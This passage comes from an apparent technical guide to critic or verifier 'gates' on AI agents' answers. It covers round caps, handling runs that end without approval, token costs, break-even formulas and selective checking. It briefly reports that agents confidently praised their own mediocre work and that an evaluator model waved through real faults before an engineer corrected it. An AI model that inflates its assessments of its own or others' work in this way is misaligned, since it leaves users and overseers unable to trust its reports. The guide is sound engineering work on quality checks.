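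Passing the answer to a person makes sense when a mistake would be serious or when the agent needs something it can't get, such as the missing 2023 report. The reviewer should receive the question, the draft, the failed criterion and the evidence, so that they don't have to read a trajectory of several million tokens. Human review works only if rejections are few enough to read carefully. With an accurate agent, many rejections will be false alarms.

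Paimon combines several of these responses. The agent first revises its work based on the critics' feedback. If the critics still object after a fixed number of rounds, the program wipes the agent's memory and retries the subtask, once by default. If that also fails, the lead agent receives a failure report that summarizes the critics' last objections.

### Why the number of rounds needs a cap

Every additional check gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose a critic catches 90 percent of wrong answers and the agent never fixes its mistake. If the verdicts are independent, 10 percent of wrong answers pass on the first check, 27 percent within three checks and 88 percent within 20. Verdicts on similar drafts are usually related, so the real share would rise more slowly, but extra rounds can't lower it.

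More criticism can also disrupt work that was going well. In *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026) tested an agent on ScienceWorld, a text-based environment with elementary science tasks. When the agent got stuck, a 7-billion-parameter critic model proposed a short list of actions. With up to three critic calls, the average score was 64.33. Raising the limit to six cut it to 52.95, barely above the 51.67 that the agent scored with neither the critic nor its accompanying action filter.

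Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira conclude that a critic used too often interrupts runs that would have succeeded. The size of the drop is surprising, because the agent averaged only 1.35 effective critic calls per run with the limit at three. The result comes from a single comparison with a small model, and the critic intervened during the run. It is a good reason to test a higher limit before adopting it, but it doesn't establish that three is the right limit for a gate on final answers.

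In other experiments, too, most of the benefit came early. When Li and colleagues allowed up to five interventions per run, the first produced at least 70 percent of the best gain for every method that helped. DeepVerifier, which does check final answers, achieved nearly all its improvement within four rounds. A cap of two to four rounds is therefore a sensible starting point.

### When the rounds run out

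A cap on the number of drafts means the loop can end without an approval. An Outcomes session goes idle after the grader approves the work or rejects the last permitted draft, and the agent's files may be in the output folder in either case. A program that waits for the session to go idle and then downloads the files could therefore deliver a rejected draft as if it had passed.

The program should release the work as approved only if the result is `satisfied`. The designer should choose in advance what the program does if the result is `max_iterations_reached`. It can withhold the work, pass it to a person or, if an imperfect draft is still useful, return it with a list of the criteria it failed. The program should also keep earlier drafts, because a late revision may have broken something that was right.

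What the program returns after the last rejection can depend on the reason for it. If the critic found that the annual report contradicts the $412 million figure, the program should not return that figure, even with a warning. If the critic rejected the answer only because it couldn't open the report, the user may still want to know that a directory lists $412 million for 2024 and that the 2025 figure is unconfirmed.

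Developers should also record how often runs end this way and which criterion is responsible. Nowicki and Bhat note that if every run reaches the cap with the same kind of fault, the agent can't act on the feedback. More rounds will only repeat the failure, so the developer has to rewrite the criterion or give the agent what it needs to meet it.

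## What a gate costs and when it is worth the money

A gate adds to the cost of every answer, including those that were already correct. The critic reads text, writes a critique and may call tools while the user waits. When the critic rejects an answer, the agent has to revise it, which often costs more than the critique.

### The price of one critique

Providers charge by the token. For the models below, a token that the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads. The table gives prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* as of November 2026. "Cached input" is text that the provider has already processed in a recent call.

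| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50 | $0.05 | $2.50 |

Suppose a critic reads a question, a rubric and an answer totaling 2,000 tokens, then writes a 1,000-token critique. With Fable 5.2, the reading costs 1.6 cents and the writing costs 4 cents. The next table adds more for the critic to read, using Anthropic's estimate that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens.

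| What the critic reads | Tokens read | Fable 5.2 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, rubric and answer | 2,000 | $0.056 | $0.0007 |
| The same and two web pages | 7,000 | $0.096 | $0.0012 |
| Question, rubric, answer and a trajectory | 202,000 | $1.66 | $0.10 |

Reading this trajectory makes the Fable critique about 30 times as expensive, and 200,000 tokens is short for a research agent. Wan and colleagues' runs averaged 8.2 million tokens. At that length, reading alone would cost about $66 with Fable 5.2, and the critic would have to read the run in pieces. Coding runs can be much shorter. *LatentSift* (2026) describes a way to choose among 16 attempts by a coding agent. Its verifier used an average of 22,900 tokens per call for one agent and 51,700 for another.

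Tool calls add fees and input tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge one cent per web search, plus the price of the tokens in the results. Like the agent, the critic rereads its whole conversation at every model call, which *FlowPlan* (2026) identifies as a driver of token use in coding agents. Suppose the critic starts with 2,000 tokens, runs a search that returns 5,000 and then opens a page of 25,000. It makes three model calls, with inputs of 2,000, 7,000 and 32,000 tokens. If it writes 1,500 tokens, the critique costs about 40 cents with Fable 5.2 and 1.5 cents with Haiku 5.5, two thirds of which is the search fee.

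### What prompt caching changes

Cached text costs a fortieth of the normal price to read on Fable 5.2. If the agent runs on Fable and the critique takes place in the same conversation, the 200,000-token trajectory is probably still in the cache. Reading it then costs 4 cents instead of $1.60, and the whole critique costs about 10 cents.

The discount applies only when a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, as Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) explains. A critic in a fresh context has its own instructions at the top, so everything below them is billed at full price. Switching to a different model also loses the discount, because each model has its own cache. A critique of this trajectory by Haiku 5.5 would therefore cost about 10 cents, as much as one by Fable with its cache. Below 100,000 tokens, Haiku's lower rate applies, which makes it the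 cheaper of the two.

Caching thus gives a price advantage to reviews in the agent's own conversation, but there the agent's earlier reasoning can sway the critic. A critic in a new conversation can still use its own cache. If the program asks three narrow questions about the same 50,000-token annual report in separate calls, reading the report three times costs $1.20 with Fable at the normal rate. With caching, the first reading costs 50 cents, a quarter more than normal, because the text is also stored for five minutes. The other two readings cost a cent each, for a total of 52 cents.

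Storing a source just in case the answer needs a recheck is less attractive. For the same report, storage adds 10 cents to every first critique and saves 39 cents on each recheck, so it saves money only if more than about a quarter of answers need a recheck.

### What the revisions add

Let G be the price of a critique, R the price of a revision and q the share of answers that the critic rejects. If the program allows one revision and then checks the result once more,

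added cost per answer = G + q(R + G), where q = (1 − p)c + pf

Suppose an agent is right 90 percent of the time (p = 0.9) and a critic rejects 60 percent of wrong answers (c = 0.6) and 10 percent of right ones (f = 0.1). A critique costs $0.10, roughly the price of the Fable critique with two web pages, and a revision costs $1. Out of every 100 answers, the critic rejects six wrong ones and nine right ones, so the rejection rate q is 0.15. The added cost is $0.10 + 0.15 × $1.10, or about 27 cents an answer.

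If revision repairs half of the rejected wrong answers and spoils a tenth of the rejected right ones, the accuracy formula from earlier gives a gain of 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 points. Dividing the cost by the gain gives the point at which the gate breaks even:

$0.265 ÷ 0.021 = $12.62

The gate is therefore worth its cost if a wrong answer costs the user at least about $13 more than a right one. Someone who earns $50 an hour makes that in roughly 15 minutes, so the gate is worth it for them if finding and undoing a mistake takes longer. The recheck accounts for only 1.5 cents of the gate's cost. The gain of 2.1 points assumes that the program returns the revised answer regardless of the recheck's result, so the recheck is worth its cost only if the program withholds or flags answers that fail it.

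Revisions account for 15 of the 27 cents, and 9 of those 15 cents go to reworking answers that were already right. This makes false alarms a better target for savings than the critic's price. Halving the price of a critique would lower the break-even point to about $10, while halving the false-alarm rate would lower it to about $8.50.

A program can also send rejected answers to a person, in which case R is the cost of that person's time. If a review takes five minutes at $60 an hour, the average added cost is $0.10 + 0.15 × $5 = $0.85. A reviewer who corrects every error and leaves every right answer alone would raise accuracy by 6 points, so the break-even point is about $14. At these prices, such a reviewer is about as cost-effective as an automatic revision that succeeds half the time.

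The same formula gives the average added wait, with seconds in place of dollars. If a critique takes 20 seconds and a revision 40, the gate adds 20 seconds for 85 percent of users and 80 seconds for the rest, an average of 29. Anthropic's fast mode speeds up Fable's writing by up to 2.5 times for double the price. Batch processing halves the price but doesn't suit a user who is waiting for the answer.

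### Better agents and the evaluator that became overhead

The next table varies the agent's base accuracy and keeps everything else the same.

| Base accuracy | Answers rejected | Added cost | Change in accuracy | Gate pays if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | $0.49 | +14.5 points | $3.34 |
| 80% | 20% | $0.32 | +5.2 points | $6.15 |
| 90% | 15% | $0.27 | +2.1 points | $12.62 |
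| 95% | 12.5% | $0.24 | +0.55 points | $43 |
| 97% | 11.5% | $0.23 | −0.07 points | Never |

As the agent's accuracy rises from 50 to 95 percent, the cost falls by half but the gain falls by 96 percent. Above about 96.8 percent accuracy, this gate breaks more answers than it repairs. Real gates may start doing so at a lower accuracy, since a better agent's remaining errors are often harder to catch. If the gate caught 30 percent of errors instead of 60, the break-even point for the agent with 90 percent accuracy would rise to about $39.

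In March 2026, Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, described a system he had built in which one agent planned an app, a second built it and a third, the evaluator, tested it. He had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was still lenient, but it was much easier to make sceptical than an agent judging its own work.

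The evaluator still took several rounds of work. In early runs it tested superficially, and it judged real faults unimportant and approved the app. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. The finished evaluator clicked through the running app as a user would and judged it against detailed criteria, including 27 for the level editor alone.

The first comparison used Claude Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. A single agent produced an app that looked fine, but the game did not respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game at over 20 times the cost. The extra money also paid for a much larger app, because the planner had expanded the request into 16 features, and the account doesn't isolate what the evaluator added.

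When Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed parts of the system and moved the evaluator from the end of each stage to the end of the run. The evaluator had become overhead on tasks that the new model already did reliably, but it still helped on harder parts of an app. A later run produced a music program in about four hours for $124. In that run, the evaluator found that users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing.

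This evidence comes from a few runs that one engineer judged himself, with no catch or false-alarm rates. But it agrees with the table, so a developer should measure a gate again after upgrading the agent.

### Costs in larger experiments

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. Three of these methods reject the agent's attempt to finish and tell it to continue, so that it checks its own work again. Four use a separate critic, which starts in a fresh context, runs its own checks in the agent's workspace and returns its findings for revision. The critic was Qwen3.7-Plus for all seven models. Costs include the critique and the revisions, and a cost of 1.25× is 25 percent more than the cost of the agent alone.

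| | Terminal-Bench gain | Cost | SWE-bench Verified gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the attempt to finish | 2.1–6.0 points | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1–6.2 points | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic | 5.9–9.5 points | 1.13–1.25× | 3.9–6.6 points | 1.00–1.04× |

The separate critic cost much less and did at least as well on average. One likely reason is that an agent told only that its work was not accepted has to search for a fault in an already long conversation, while a critic's findings identify one. If the original run costs a dollar, the break-even point based on the Terminal-Bench figures is at most about $4 per wrong answer. This is lower than in the worked example largely because the gains are larger.

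These are averages over models that responded very differently. On SWE-bench, one design raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.7 Code by 16.1 points and lowered that of GLM-5.2 by 3.4. There is also little reason to always pay for the critic to read the agent's trajectory as well as its changes. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were 8.4 and 9.5 points with the trajectory and 5.9 and 6.9 without it, but on SWE-bench they were 6.1 and 3.9 with it and 5.1 and 6.6 without it.

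Checking has cost far more in other systems. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that ChatDev, in which several agents write software together, used an average of 59.4 percent of its tokens on reviewing and revising code across 30 tasks. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that applying different kinds of verifier to a single output multiplied cost by up to 53.2 and waiting time by up to 28.9. Those are the worst cases, and some of the methods used several rounds of reasoning, but they show how much the cost depends on the design.

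### Checking only some answers

A program can avoid most of the gate's cost by gating only the answers where a mistake is expensive. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 answers would cost $100 each if wrong and the other 800 would cost $1 each. With the rates from the worked example, a gate on all 1,000 costs $265 and prevents about $420 in losses on the 200 high-stakes answers and $17 on the rest. A gate on only the 200 costs $53 and still prevents the $420 in losses.

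Gating only the doubtful answers can work almost as well, if the program can identify them. Suppose some signal picks out 30 percent of the answers, and the agent is right on only 75 percent of these. Gating this group alone would gain 2.0 of the 2.1 points for 10 cents an answer instead of 27. The signal has to come from something other than the answer's wording, because a wrong answer can be worded confidently.

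An agent's stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding which answers to review. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash state its confidence on 100 reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard, planning to skip the review when confidence was high enough. They tried thresholds from 60 to 90 percent. Every first answer cleared even the highest, so the critic would have reviewed none of them, although only about four in five were right.

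AWS's *AGENTCOST01-BP01 Use the reflection pattern to design efficient agent reasoning loops* instead recommends having a small model or a simple rule outside the agent rate each answer, and running the full review only if the rating is low. AWS also advises developers to record results by type of task and to switch the review off for types that never benefit. Both suggestions are sensible, and the second is easier to get right because it relies on measured results rather than a prediction about each answer.

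Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested selective checking during a coding agent's run. A model with 4 billion parameters scored each action that the agent proposed. When the score was low, the agent proposed alternatives and the small model chose among them. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent:

| Checking | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
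|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35× |
| Selected steps, by the small model | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09× |

The gain of 1.7 points is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the cost figure excludes the small model. The gap between 1.09× and 3.35× is too large for either caveat to explain. In a preliminary test, checking only the steps where the agent was finishing its work did as well as checking every step, at 1.29 times the original cost instead of 2.32 times. Checks at fixed intervals did not bring the same benefit. This gives some support for placing a check near the end of a run, though these checks compared possible actions rather than judging final answers.

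### A cheap check before an expensive one

A cheap critic can check every answer and send only the ones it rejects to a strong critic. Suppose the cheap critic costs 1.5 cents an answer and rejects 80 percent of wrong answers and 30 percent of right ones. The strong critic from the worked example then checks only 35 of every 100 answers. If the two critics' errors are independent, both reject 48 percent of the wrong answers but only 3 percent of the right ones. The added cost falls from 27 to 13 cents an answer, and accuracy still rises by 2.1 points because the drop in false alarms makes up for the additional missed errors. Real critics make some of the same errors, so the saving would probably be smaller.

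The strong critic reviews only the answers that the cheap one rejects, so the cheap critic should reject too many rather than too few. The comparison of weak and strong critics showed that whether a small model can do this job depends on what it has to check.

Ordinary code can be cheaper still. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that check whether the references in a paper are real. Rule-based programs cost a fraction of a cent per reference, and a single model call costs cents. Running the model as an agent costs two to five times as much as a single call, without gains to match. Even the single call is worth the money mainly where false references are common or where a person later sorts out the false alarms.

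A cheap filter saves money only on the steps that follow it. *LatentSift* cut the number of verifier calls from 16 to about four per task, which reduced verifier tokens by 79 percent for one agent. Total tokens fell by only 49 percent because the system also generated tests in nearly every task, using about 244,000 tokens each time.

### Stopping when the critic approves

Yu and colleagues tested a loop that ends when the critique consists of the word "CONFIRMED". Otherwise the model revises its answer, up to a fixed number of model calls. When the limit was two calls, one for the draft and one for the critique, the critique confirmed the first draft on 85 of the 100 questions. The paper states in one passage that the critique rarely confirmed the first draft, since every question took more than one call, but even a confirmed first draft takes two calls.

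On 500 BIG-Bench Hard questions, a review loop that always made three calls used about 2,650 tokens per question and got 71.2 percent right. A loop that could stop early used about 1,050 tokens and got 74.0 percent right. A single answer with no review used about 890 tokens and got 73.8 percent right, so on these questions the loop that could stop early was barely more accurate than no review.

The critic's verdicts explain part of this. Of every 100 answers, 26 were wrong, and the critic rejected only 10 of those (38 percent). It also rejected 6 of the 74 right ones (8 percent). A confirmation ended the loop at low cost, but about one confirmed answer in five was wrong.

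The loop did better on maths, raising accuracy from 93.6 to 97.8 percent on GSM8K for 84 percent more tokens, and from 26.2 to 40.4 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, for 156 percent more. The MATH gain is a doubtful measure of error correction. Qwen2.5-72B, the other model in the study, started at 31.6 percent, far below its usual score, so part of the gain may again come from formatting.
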